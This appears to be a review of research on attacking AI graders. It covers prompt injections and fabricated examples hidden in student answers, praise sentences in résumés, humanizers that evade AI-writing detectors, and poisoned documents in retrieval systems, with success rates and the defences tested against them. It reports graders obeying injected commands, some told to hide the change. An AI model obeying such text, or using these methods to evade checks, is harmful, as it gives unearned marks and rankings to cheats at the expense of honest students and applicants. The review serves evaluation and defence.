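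The results for GPT-5 mini give another reason to doubt the success rate. In one of the defence tests described below, hand-written commands "succeeded" on 54.0% of the answers it graded, with an average improvement of 10.5%. But a whole mark is worth at least 25% of the scale, so if 54% of the answers had each gained one, the average would have risen by at least 13.5%. Either many other answers lost marks, or the count includes rises of a fraction of a mark, which averaging five runs before comparing scores can produce. With such averaging, almost every score would rise or fall slightly, $c$ would be close to 1, and a useless attack could reach a success rate near 50%.

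The success rate can't go higher than that by chance, because $c$ can't exceed 1. Noise therefore doesn't explain the rates of 84% for Gemini 3 Flash and 100% for Llama, and their average improvements are also far too large to be noise. The success rate can also be biased downward, because an answer that already has full marks can't rise and so counts as a failed manipulation, however readily the grader follows instructions. On balance, the average improvement is the better number for a college to request from a vendor, along with the size of the scale.

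### Where the two studies agree

The two studies' results differ partly because they used different metrics, but more because they tested different models. Wharton mainly tested flagship models, while Michigan State tested cheaper models from the same three companies, plus two small open models. Where the comparison is fairest, the results match quite well. Simple commands had almost no effect on either Claude model, and GPT-4o mini, the only small model Wharton tested, inflated grades as readily as the Michigan State results would suggest.

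This is a practical worry for colleges. A company that marks thousands of scripts a week has a reason to use the cheaper model, and a college may not be able to tell from the product's name which model it uses.

The two studies also used different attacks. Wharton's experiment used only commands, and nothing like the fabricated examples that got past Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have ignored such examples too, but neither study's results can establish that.

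The effect of the task is harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro was most vulnerable on Wharton's longer papers, so length alone clearly doesn't protect a grader. This result is unexpected because an injection can easily be longer than a two-sentence chemistry answer but makes up very little of a research paper, which ought to make short answers easier to attack.

A student who pasted a blunt command into an essay in late 2025 would have gained almost nothing from most of the flagship graders but a lot from several small ones. The evidence on fabricated examples comes from only one study, but it is the more worrying of the two for a college that has already bought a good model.

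### Warnings in the grading prompt

The easiest defence is to warn the grader about manipulation. Li and colleagues wrote three warnings and placed them at different points in the grading prompt. One comes before the student's answer, marks where the answer begins and ends, and tells the model to treat everything inside as untrusted. Another follows the answer, lists common tricks and tells the model to disregard them. The last restates that only the official rubric counts and limits the output to valid scores. A fourth version combines all three.

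The warnings changed honest students' marks by less than 1% on average. They weakened the hand-written commands and the fabricated examples, but for most graders other than Claude the attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time. The table gives the success rate for each attack, with the average improvement in brackets. It also shows the results for PIGuard, a model that screens answers before they reach the grader.

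| Grader | Defence | Hand-written commands | Machine-refined commands | Fabricated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Warning | 54.0% (+10.5%) | 40.7% (+5.3%) | 72.8% (+11.9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | PIGuard | 6.3% (+2.6%) | 3.4% (+0.2%) | 14.8% (+4.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Warning | 56.3% (+32.0%) | 18.2% (+1.6%) | 56.3% (+20.7%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | PIGuard | 22.2% (+5.1%) | 17.3% (+4.3%) | 23.0% (+7.9%) |
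| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Warning | 3.3% (−3.0%) | 3.6% (−2.9%) | 40.1% (+12.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PIGuard | 0.8% (+0.1%) | 0.5% (−0.2%) | 15.6% (+6.1%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Warning | 23.2% (+3.8%) | 25.6% (+6.6%) | 84.4% (+40.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | PIGuard | 4.1% (+0.7%) | 6.1% (+1.6%) | 16.9% (+8.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warning | 94.9% (+55.0%) | 20.1% (−4.6%) | 72.7% (+29.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIGuard | 7.0% (+2.3%) | 10.7% (+2.5%) | 18.2% (+5.1%) |

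The warning had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B when the student's command was hand-written. It worked fairly well against commands on Qwen3-4B, another small open model, but fabricated examples still succeeded 84% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a student who tried a command lost about 3% of the scale on average, which is roughly what a college would want.

The researchers also measured attention weights in Qwen3-4B, the numbers that govern how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The warning placed before the answer cut attention to a hand-written command by 54.5%, while the two placed after the answer cut it by about 28% and 32%. Li and colleagues suggest that a warning works better when the model processes it before the injection. This evidence comes from one small model, and attention is an unreliable guide to why a model gives a particular output, but putting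 the warning first takes no extra effort.

The figure of under 1% applies to these particular warnings. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on two computer science exams. A short preamble telling the model to be strict pushed 14 of 17 open models out of the usable range, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The researchers traced the damage to two sentences about withholding credit. In two of the three models they examined more closely, a single sentence ruling out partial credit was enough to stop the grading. The study wasn't about cheating, but a teacher who adds a stern paragraph to deter injections could harm honest students more than the injections would. After any change to the grading prompt, someone should re-mark a batch of ordinary work and compare the results with the earlier marks.

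### Guard models

In the table, PIGuard beats the warnings in almost every pairing. It is a model trained to detect prompt injections. Li and colleagues compared it with several others, including OSS-Guard, a general-purpose guard that works from a written policy. These were the two best performers across the four question sets:

| Attack | Guard | Share of injections caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
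|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written commands | PIGuard | 93.9% | 99.6% |
| Hand-written commands | OSS-Guard | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Machine-refined commands | PIGuard | 88.0% | 99.5% |
| Machine-refined commands | OSS-Guard | 6.5% | 73.9% |
| Fabricated examples | PIGuard | 78.1% | 98.5% |
| Fabricated examples | OSS-Guard | 3.3% | 37.2% |

OSS-Guard detects well-known attacks very well but is nearly useless against others. A vendor who tested it only on familiar commands could honestly report a detection rate of nearly 96%.

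Even PIGuard did worse on some question sets than its average suggests. It caught every hand-written command in three of the sets, but only about three-quarters of those in the school essays, which are the closest material in this study to ordinary college coursework. Perhaps injections are harder to spot in longer texts. On the earth science questions, it caught only about half of the answers with fabricated examples. Llama Guard, a well-known filter for harmful conversations, caught essentially nothing, because an instruction to award full marks isn't the kind of harm it is designed to detect. A college that sees the word "guard" on a product page could easily assume that the tool catches such instructions.

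The results for PIGuard in the larger table also somewhat overstate its effectiveness. Li and colleagues gave every flagged answer the mark its clean version had received, as if somebody had removed the injection perfectly. In a real course, a person would have to open the file and decide what to do. Between a third and a half of the test answers contained an injection, so a larger share of alarms would be false in a class where cheating is rare. The researchers also didn't refine any of their attacks against PIGuard itself, as an adaptive attacker would.

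The same study also tested a filter that reads the grader's explanation after it has marked the work. In many successful attacks, the explanation mentioned following an updated instruction, which such a filter could catch. But a student can also instruct the grader not to mention the change, as Wharton's long injection did.

### Unprotected prompts and ordinary chat assistants

Many teachers will paste a rubric and an essay into whatever assistant they have, without installing a guard or writing a warning. Two other studies come closer to that situation.

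In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether models can grade Estonian exam essays as well as human examiners. They also ran a small test of prompt injection, which they describe as "not a systematic analysis". They took 100 random essays from the ninth-grade trial exam, attached the same one-sentence command to each, and had GPT-4.1 grade them with no protection in the prompt. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with increases ranging from 2 to 16 points.

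Noise can't explain that pattern, because it would have lowered some of the scores. The 6.43-point rise is also large. GPT-4.1 gave the full set of ninth-grade essays about 18 points on average, so the rise covers roughly 70% of the distance from that average to full marks.

Splitting the grade into parts didn't prevent the rise. The researchers had each essay graded in nine separate requests, one per criterion, with a maximum of 3 points each, and every request included the command along with the essay.

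*When AI Is Fooled*, the study of the offline exam, tested six chat assistants with their default settings in August 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot. It used 32 real answers to a business course question, marked from 0 to 12. The hidden command was to award either a pass (at least 4) or a place in the top group (at least 9). An attack counted as a success only if the grade reached that target, a stricter test than Michigan State's.

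When the teacher graded one essay per session, the attack succeeded every time with every assistant. Requests for a pass raised the grade by about 1.4 to 2.3 points on average, and requests for a top mark by 3.8 to 5.6. The researchers had adjusted the wording of the requests in trial runs, so these results show what a student with time to practise could do.

When the teacher uploaded the whole class at once, the success rate for top marks fell to between 9% and 63%, and the average gain fell to between 0.4 and 2.0 points. The researchers conclude that batches amplify the bias, but by their own figures a student who cheats gains less in a batch. The grading itself was worse in batches. Even without an injection, the assistants marked more generously, so four of the six failed nobody, and some repeated the same comment for different students. The lower success rate is therefore not a good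 reason to grade in bulk.

The AI graders' comments sometimes revealed the manipulation by contradicting the grade. DeepSeek followed a hidden instruction to give one failing answer a 9, but described the analysis as "critically underdeveloped". Grok did something similar. But Copilot's comments usually matched the inflated grade, so a teacher who looks for contradictions will catch only some of the cases.

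### An attack that few students could carry out

*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models only had to decide whether an answer was right or wrong. One attack added a short role-play instruction and succeeded in 38% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. The other used an optimisation program to find a string of tokens that would push the model towards the wanted verdict, and succeeded in 15% to 28% of cases.

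The averages hide large differences between models of the same family. In every dataset, the role-play instruction worked at least 98% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and no more than about 8% of the time on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Only the larger model had been trained to follow instructions, which may explain why it followed the student's.

The Michigan State team criticises *GradingAttack* for measuring success only through lost grading accuracy, which is of no interest to a student who wants a higher mark. The criticism isn't quite accurate, because *GradingAttack* counts a success when the grader returns the target verdict, and uses accuracy in a separate score for how well the attack avoids notice. The team also objects that the attacks are tailored to each question and need access that students don't have. This is fair for the optimised strings, since the search for them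 requires the model's internal numbers and a lot of computing power.

It is only partly fair for the role-play instruction, which is the same for every question. But that instruction worked best when added after the entire grading prompt, where no student can write. On a set of Chinese college entrance exam problems, it succeeded about 49% of the time in that position and between 15% and 30% of the time when placed beside the student's own answer. Four of the five datasets also had no student answers, so the researchers had 42 language models write some. Both attacks did worst on the fifth, which had answers from real students. These results suggest that the published averages overstate what a student could achieve against these models.

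### Older models and newer tests

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these experiments, so Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are no longer their makers' best. The versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok in *When AI Is Fooled* are older still. None of the five studies covers the replacements. GPT-4o mini did badly in Wharton's experiment, but it was both older and smaller than the other models, so its result doesn't show that newer models resist manipulation better.

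Small open models aren't retired in the same way, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. They also appeal to colleges because they are the easiest models to run on a college's own computers, and Karjus and colleagues note that a locally monitored system would probably be preferable to a cloud service for real exams. But small models had some of the worst results in these experiments.

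Researchers are still publishing new tests. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a paper about grading programming notebooks, cites two more in education, one on panels of AI exam graders and one on models in higher and vocational education. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) covers AI judges in general, which score any kind of text. In its experiments, an adaptive attack, which searches for wording that works, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time and was the most effective method against four of the five models. Some of these experiments may predate 2026 because the work draws partly on its author's earlier studies.

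It also measured how often attacks developed on one open model worked on another, and found success rates of 50.5% to 62.6%. If that holds for graders, a student could practice on a free model on a laptop, without access to the college's tool.

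## Experiments on manipulation that contains no command

The fabricated grading examples that raised marks from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained no command to the model. Students can also try many simpler tricks that contain no command, such as padding an answer, scattering the rubric's terms through it or adding a sentence that praises the work.

### Features without the quality

A scorer can't observe how well a student understands a subject. It works from features of the text that tend to go with understanding, such as length, precise vocabulary and clear structure. Many older automated scorers do this with an explicit weighted sum:

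$$\hat{q} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_m f_m$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_m$ are measured features, $w_1$ to $w_m$ are weights that developers fit to essays marked by people, and $\hat{q}$ is the predicted mark. The prediction can be quite accurate for honest writers, because good writers tend to produce those features. But a student who raises feature $f_k$ by an amount $d$ gains $w_k d$ marks even if nothing else improves. Karjus and colleagues point out that needless synonyms and technical terms can distort a measure of vocabulary, and irrelevant references can inflate a citation count.

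A language model may have the same weakness even though it has no such list of weights, because it learned to judge from text in which the same features usually appeared alongside good work. It's harder, though, to predict which features affect its judgments.

Filters that look for commands can miss even text that closely resembles one. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe a detector that the job site Indeed built to find injected instructions in résumés. GPT-5-mini, which checks the cases that a smaller model flags, missed a three-word plea to be hired. The researchers concede that such a phrase could be a sincere appeal or an instruction to the software. Sentences that only praise the applicant are even less like commands, and most cover letters contain several of them.

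People were exploiting this weakness long before chatbots. Les Perelman's BABEL Generator turns three keywords into an essay of fluent, pompous nonsense. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that in 2014 Perelman showed that e-rater, a scoring engine used for the GRE graduate admissions test, consistently gave such essays 5 or 6 out of 6. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), neural networks gave one BABEL essay lower marks, 22 and 18 out of 30. The test's owner replied in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) that software could flag these essays without harming honest ones, but acknowledged that this was only one way to game a scorer. In 2020, pupils on the Edgenuity learning platform used a simpler method. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*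 quotes the platform's rule that, for some activities, an answer scored 100% if it contained at least one expected keyword and 0% if it contained none. One professor's child went from 50% to full marks by adding a list of likely keywords to two proper sentences. Teachers could review the marks, but students complained that they didn't seem to. According to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, more than 20,000 US schools were using the platform, and copying the question into the answer box could also earn a perfect score.

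### One sentence of praise in a résumé

The clearest recent experiment comes from recruitment. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, gave a model a real advertisement for an IT support job and ten invented résumés, and asked it to rank the candidates from 1 to 10 without ties. The résumés shared a template, and the researchers used years of relevant experience to represent quality. Some candidates had five years, the minimum for the job, and others had ten.

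In each test, the researchers added one sentence to one résumé. The first version described the candidate as excellent, without adding a qualification or giving an order. The second instructed the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. The researchers shuffled the résumés between rounds, ran 100 rounds per set-up, and compared each candidate's rank with and without the sentence. The table shows the average number of places gained and, in brackets, the share of trials in which the candidate rose.

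| Pool | Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Praise only | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have 5 years | 5 years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| All have 5 years | 5 years | GPT-4o mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Half have 5 years, half have 10 | 10 years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| Half have 5 years, half have 10 | 10 years | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
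| Half have 5 years, half have 10 | 5 years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| Half have 5 years, half have 10 | 5 years | GPT-4o mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

When all ten candidates had equal experience, one sentence of empty praise moved the average candidate in DeepSeek's ranking from 5.5 to about 1.3, and the command did no better. The effect of the praise was close to the maximum possible. The average gain can't exceed 4.5 places, and the success rate can't exceed 90% because a candidate who is already first can't rise. A filter that removed every command would not have reduced the advantage gained from praise.

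GPT-4o mini mostly ignored the praise but often followed the command. However, its average gain of 0.6 places looks strange beside a success rate of only 7%, because the successes would have to average at least 8.6 places and the most anyone can climb is 9. That is possible, but it makes the row hard to trust.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that praise works less well when candidates differ in quality, and that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. This seems to understate the effect on DeepSeek. The less experienced candidates rose in 41% of trials, and their average gain over all trials was 3.0 places, so those who rose must have climbed at least 7.4 places on average. Even if they had all started in last place, they would have finished at an average rank of 2.6 or better, above most of the candidates with twice the experience.

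Another reason experienced candidates gain less is that they have fewer places to climb. If they already hold the top five places, they can rise only two places on average.

### When several applicants do it

The researchers then added the sentence to more of the résumés. When DeepSeek screened equally experienced candidates, the benefit to each applicant fell steadily, and the success rate approached zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence. They describe screening as more resilient under these conditions.

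Applicants who leave the sentence out might disagree. There are only ten places, so every place one candidate gains is a place another loses. If $k$ out of $n$ candidates use the sentence and gain an average of $g$ places, the rest lose an average of

$$\frac{k}{n-k}\,g$$

places each. If eight out of ten use it and gain a quarter of a place each, the two honest candidates lose a whole place each. A tiny average gain can therefore hide a larger penalty for honesty. Baxi and colleagues didn't model the effect on these candidates, and say so among their limitations.

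They also tested only two models, one job and one short sentence of each type. Real résumés differ in skills, employers and writing style, which could make a sentence of praise matter less or more. The direction of the effect on DeepSeek is hard to doubt, but its size could be very different in other settings.

### Admissions essays and scholarships

No published experiment seems to have added unsupported self-praise to admissions essays or scholarship applications and measured how an AI scorer responds. The résumé result probably applies best to scholarship shortlists, where the tool has to rank applicants with similar records. It is a weaker guide to tools that score each essay separately against a detailed rubric. Most admissions essays also contain self-promotion, so one more flattering sentence may not stand out.

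The closest evidence from real applications concerns polished writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. In the final year, GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 56% of applicants as having submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited it.

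The researchers also built an AI scorer for the essays. A language model rated seven qualities, such as grammar, voice and evidence of leadership, and a formula combined the ratings using weights fitted to admissions officers' scores. The AI scorer's results had a 70% correlation with the officers' ratings. Essay scores rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because grammar, style and clarity improved, while measures of substance improved less. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for applicants' strength. This is roughly what the theory of features without quality predicts, but it isn't proof, because an assistant can also help someone express a real achievement.

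AI-written essays impressed the human readers less. After adjusting for other differences between applicants, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay reduced the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or 2.6 points when they also hold essay quality constant. The programme didn't use a detector, but its staff could partly recognise AI writing. If shown one AI essay and one human essay, they would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time.

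Staff gave particularly low scores to essays they thought were very likely to be AI-written. The AI scorer also marked these essays down, but by less. A college that replaced its readers with such a scorer might therefore reduce the penalty that currently discourages applicants from submitting generated essays. The study can't rule out hidden differences between applicants who used AI and those who didn't, so the exact size of that penalty is uncertain.

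An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) found that e-rater tended to score AI-generated essays higher than human raters did. The paper attributes this to the essays' nearly faultless language and to shallow content that human raters noticed.

### Length, stock phrases and authority

Newer scorers may be better at ignoring padding. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested an AI scorer that assesses skills such as teamwork from short answers about workplace and group situations. GPT-5-series models identify relevant features in each answer, and a statistical formula turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers from 318 students in several ways and rescored them.

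| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add one stock phrase about behaving respectfully | 3.28 |
| Rewrite in very simple language | 2.89 |
| Rewrite in more advanced language | 3.22 |
| Swap with an answer to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
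| Swap with an answer to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Length alone did not raise scores. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average score unchanged, and repeating the answer lowered it. Walsh and Ivan report the opposite result from an earlier test in Ravindran and Choi (2025), *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, where repeating an answer raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Walsh and Ivan attribute this to an older kind of scorer, although the earlier paper's title also describes the systems as LLM-based. A vendor's claim to use a language model is therefore not enough to show whether padding would raise scores.

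The results for style are less reassuring than Walsh and Ivan suggest. The simplest and most advanced versions differed by a third of a point, although Walsh and Ivan emphasise that moderate changes in reading level made little difference. One memorised phrase added 0.17 points, and they didn't test several such phrases together.

The swapped answers also suggest how a prepared generic response might score. Answers to a different question about the same skill kept about two-thirds of the marks above the minimum. These were ordinary students' answers, paired with new questions at random, so a carefully prepared generic answer might do better. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which administers the assessment. They also designed the scorer to disregard writing quality, so their results may not hold for an essay grader that is supposed to reward it.

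The effect of a confident tone is harder to separate from the effect of content, and the closest evidence concerns labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025) asked GPT-4o and a Gemini model to choose between pairs of answers, then swapped the labels describing where each answer came from. The models favoured answers labelled "Expert" over those labelled as human, and answers labelled as human over those labelled as AI. In a set of creative writing comparisons, swapping the dates 2025 and 1950 between the two texts shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. The paper calls the bias unacknowledged because a label can change a model's verdict without appearing in its explanation.

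A claim of expertise in an essay could therefore plausibly help, but students don't usually attach source labels to their work, and both models are now old. No published test seems to show whether current AI graders reward invented references in student work. This is worth testing because a grader that can't look up a source can judge the citation only by its form.

Small changes in wording can also make an AI's assessment more favorable. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) altered the text of research papers under AI review, using standard techniques for misleading language models. Scores generally rose, and the reviews contained fewer criticisms. Research papers are longer than most coursework, and AI reviewers do a different job from graders, but the result is further evidence that an attack can work without addressing the model.

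### Detectors, where the user wants a low score

AI-writing detectors have the same weakness, since they also use surface features to estimate how likely it is that a model produced a text. A student who used AI wants that estimate to be low, and tools called humanizers rewrite AI text to remove the features that detectors respond to. According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), monthly leaderboards now compare 11 to 14 humanizers and publish the scores that 5 to 7 commercial detectors give their output. A student can therefore see which humanizers currently work without testing them.

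In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested one humanizer, Undetectable AI. They collected 642 abstracts of published articles in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each, two by rewriting the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. The researchers scored all the abstracts with two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, before and after humanizing.

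| Detector | Date of abstracts | AI versions flagged before | AI versions flagged after | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 2013–15 | 80.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Pangram | 2023–25 | 86.5% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| GPTZero | 2013–15 | 55.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 2023–25 | 61.6% | 3.9% | 8.9% |

The drop after humanizing is so large that small details of the method can hardly explain it. The last column is harder to interpret. Nobody was using ChatGPT in 2015, so any flag on the older abstracts would have been false, and the detectors flagged none of them. Some of the recent abstracts may have been written with AI, so 14.9% and 8.9% are upper limits on the false-positive rates for that group. The rates also vary by subject. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts but 26.6% of theology abstracts.

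Karr and colleagues argue that honest students who use AI to edit their work face more risk than cheats who use a humanizer. They report that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the lightest rewrites, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. But their prompt asked Gemini to make each abstract sound better and more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Many colleges wouldn't count that as permitted editing, so the comparison depends on each college's rules.

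According to the appendix, Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered recent abstracts, but only 3.3% after the researchers ran them through a humanizer. A student who wrote every word but fears a false accusation therefore also has a reason to use one.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model, as a detector. It flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013–15, which predate ChatGPT. A teacher who pastes an essay into a general chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it could seriously harm an honest student.

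Humanizing also had drawbacks: it lengthened the texts from an average of 180 words to 229 and made their vocabulary less varied. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the meaning survived. *Humanized but Still True?* warns that a rewritten text can keep its overall meaning but have a wrong number, a missing name or an altered quotation. An attentive marker might catch such errors even when a detector doesn't flag the text.

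### What the detector makers reply

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker is widely used in universities, added a feature to recognise humanizers in August 2025. Campus Technology's *New Turnitin Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025) reports the company's concern that students were moving from using AI to concealing that use. In Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025), Turnitin's Annie Chechitelli says that humanizers leave "a statistical trace that can be learned and detected". That is plausible, but a humanizer's developer can respond by changing the trace.

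Karr and colleagues didn't test Turnitin's detector, so their results don't refute the company's claim. Most of their texts were also too short for the detector, which requires at least 300 words of prose and can detect the use of humanizers only in English.

Turnitin says it keeps its rate of false accusations below 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. It doesn't display scores below 20%, and it tells teachers not to treat a score as the sole basis for action. Before each update, it tests the detector on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. That is a large test, but Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on old abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study and still flagged 9% to 15% of recent ones. If honest writers have started to sound more like the AI text they read, a test on old papers won't show how often the detector wrongly flags their work now.

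Other evidence is more favorable to the detectors. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged almost none of the admissions essays from the three cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and was no more likely to flag those by international applicants. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a small test of Turnitin on 81 essays with known proportions of AI text. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but often overstated the AI share when it was small and understated it when it was large. Turnitin's Josh Johnston replied that the scores moved in the right direction and that a small set of artificially mixed essays may not represent real submissions.

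Pangram and GPTZero advertise much better accuracy than Karr and colleagues found. GPTZero claims a false-positive rate of 0.08% on its own benchmark, and Pangram claims almost no false positives for its "fully AI-generated" label. Both also have categories for partly AI-written text, but the study reduced each result to yes or no. A teacher who sees "lightly assisted" might respond differently from one who sees only a flag. But these labels don't help when a detector scores humanized text as human, and Undetectable AI promises a refund if its output is flagged.

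## Experiments on planted documents in retrieval

A planted document can also work without containing a command. If a college's chatbot fetches a page that gives the wrong refund deadline, the model can repeat the error just by answering from the text it receives, as it normally does.

### Getting fetched and getting adopted

Most research on retrieval poisoning builds on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which treats an attack as having two separate conditions. The system must retrieve the planted text for the target question, and the model must use that text in its answer.

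Let $D$ be the knowledge base, $q$ the question and $\text{sim}(q,d)$ the similarity score of a passage $d$. The software fetches the $k$ passages with the highest scores:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(q; D) = \text{the } k \text{ passages in } D \text{ with the largest } \text{sim}(q,d)$$

An attacker adds a passage $p$ that supports a false answer $r$. The attack succeeds if

$$p \in \mathcal{E}_k(q; D \cup \{p\}) \quad \text{and} \quad f(q,\, \mathcal{E}_k(q; D \cup \{p\})) = r$$

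where $f$ is the model. The chance of success is therefore the chance that the software fetches the passage, multiplied by the chance that the model adopts the claim once it has the passage.

Suppose a student asks a college chatbot for the tuition refund deadline. The knowledge base holds 20,000 genuine passages and one planted page with a false date, and the software retrieves five passages. The scores and dates in the table are invented.

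| Rank | Passage | Score | Deadline it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registrar's refund policy | 0.84 | 14 September |
| 2 | Planted page | 0.82 | 30 September |
| 3 | Student handbook, section on refunds | 0.79 | 14 September |
| 4 | How to withdraw from a course | 0.74 | None |
| 5 | Fees page from two years ago | 0.71 | 16 September |
| 6 (not fetched) | Refunds of housing deposits | 0.66 | None |

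Before the attack, the page on housing deposits was in fifth place, so the planted page only had to score more than 0.66. In general, a planted passage gets in if

$$\text{sim}(q,p) > s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th highest score among the genuine passages. The other 19,995 passages are about parking, organic chemistry and so on. They score lower and have no effect on the result. The college could add another 180,000 passages on such subjects and $s_k$ would still be 0.66.

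More passages about refunds would help. If four other offices published the policy in words as close to the question as the registrar's, the planted page would drop to sixth place and the model would not receive it. This protection depends on how well the college covers that particular question, but many local facts appear on only one page.

### Five planted passages per question

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on much larger knowledge bases, taken from three standard question-answering collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages) and HotpotQA (5.2 million), which use Wikipedia, and MS MARCO (8.8 million), which uses web pages. From each collection they took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages supporting each wrong answer. The software fetched five passages per question. The attacker could not see the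 knowledge base, the model or the program that computes similarity.

The attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of the questions, depending on the collection and on which of eight models wrote the answer. It had success rates of 94% to 100% against a chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The researchers also tried planted texts that met only one of the two conditions. These are the results for Natural Questions, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model:

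| What the five planted texts contained | Share of fetched passages that were planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| A string of characters tuned to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| A plain false statement | 48% | 69% |
| A false statement and text that resembles the question | 96% | 97% |

The third row is the most relevant to a college. Someone who wrote five false notices without considering how the search works would have succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The plain statements succeeded every time on HotpotQA and 57% of the time on MS MARCO.

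But this experiment made the second condition very easy to meet, because with five passages planted and five fetched, the model received almost no genuine text. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) makes this criticism of several influential experiments, which don't test whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence. An attacker who plants five pages about refunds on a college's website is also more likely to be noticed.

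### One planted passage

Later attacks use a single passage per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, which presents the false answer as a correction of outdated information. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, which combines a self-contained chain of evidence with appeals to authority. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented story about why the accepted answer changed. All three studies used 100 questions from each of the same three collections and had the software fetch five passages.

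| Attack | Models that wrote the answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG (Zhang and colleagues) | Four from OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 84% to 98% |
| AuthChain (*One Shot Dominance*) | Six, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 78% to 87%, averaged over models |
| ToxicRAG (Lu and colleagues) | Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61% to 91% |

A single passage of the PoisonedRAG type did worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests, at 52% to 83% when the attacker had no access to the retriever. *One Shot Dominance* gives three reasons why a lone document often fails. Models tend to favor answers that appear in several retrieved passages and answers that match what they learned in training. A document with the question pasted into it also reads unnaturally, which makes it less credible.

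The rows in the table are not a ranking. When Lu and colleagues ran CorruptRAG on their own models and data, its two versions succeeded only 28% to 77% of the time. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), another single-document study, warns that results from such re-runs can't replace the original figures because the number of planted texts and the scoring method differ.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their experiment. Each figure comes from a single run with no margin of error, and the main tests used only a small sample of each collection. For Natural Questions, the knowledge base held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, one for each target question. On average, more than two of the five fetched passages were planted, though at most one of them was written for the question being asked. That left few genuine passages to contradict it. In a separate test, they enlarged a HotpotQA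 knowledge base from 1,000 to 100,000 genuine passages and report that ToxicRAG's success varied less with size than CorruptRAG's.

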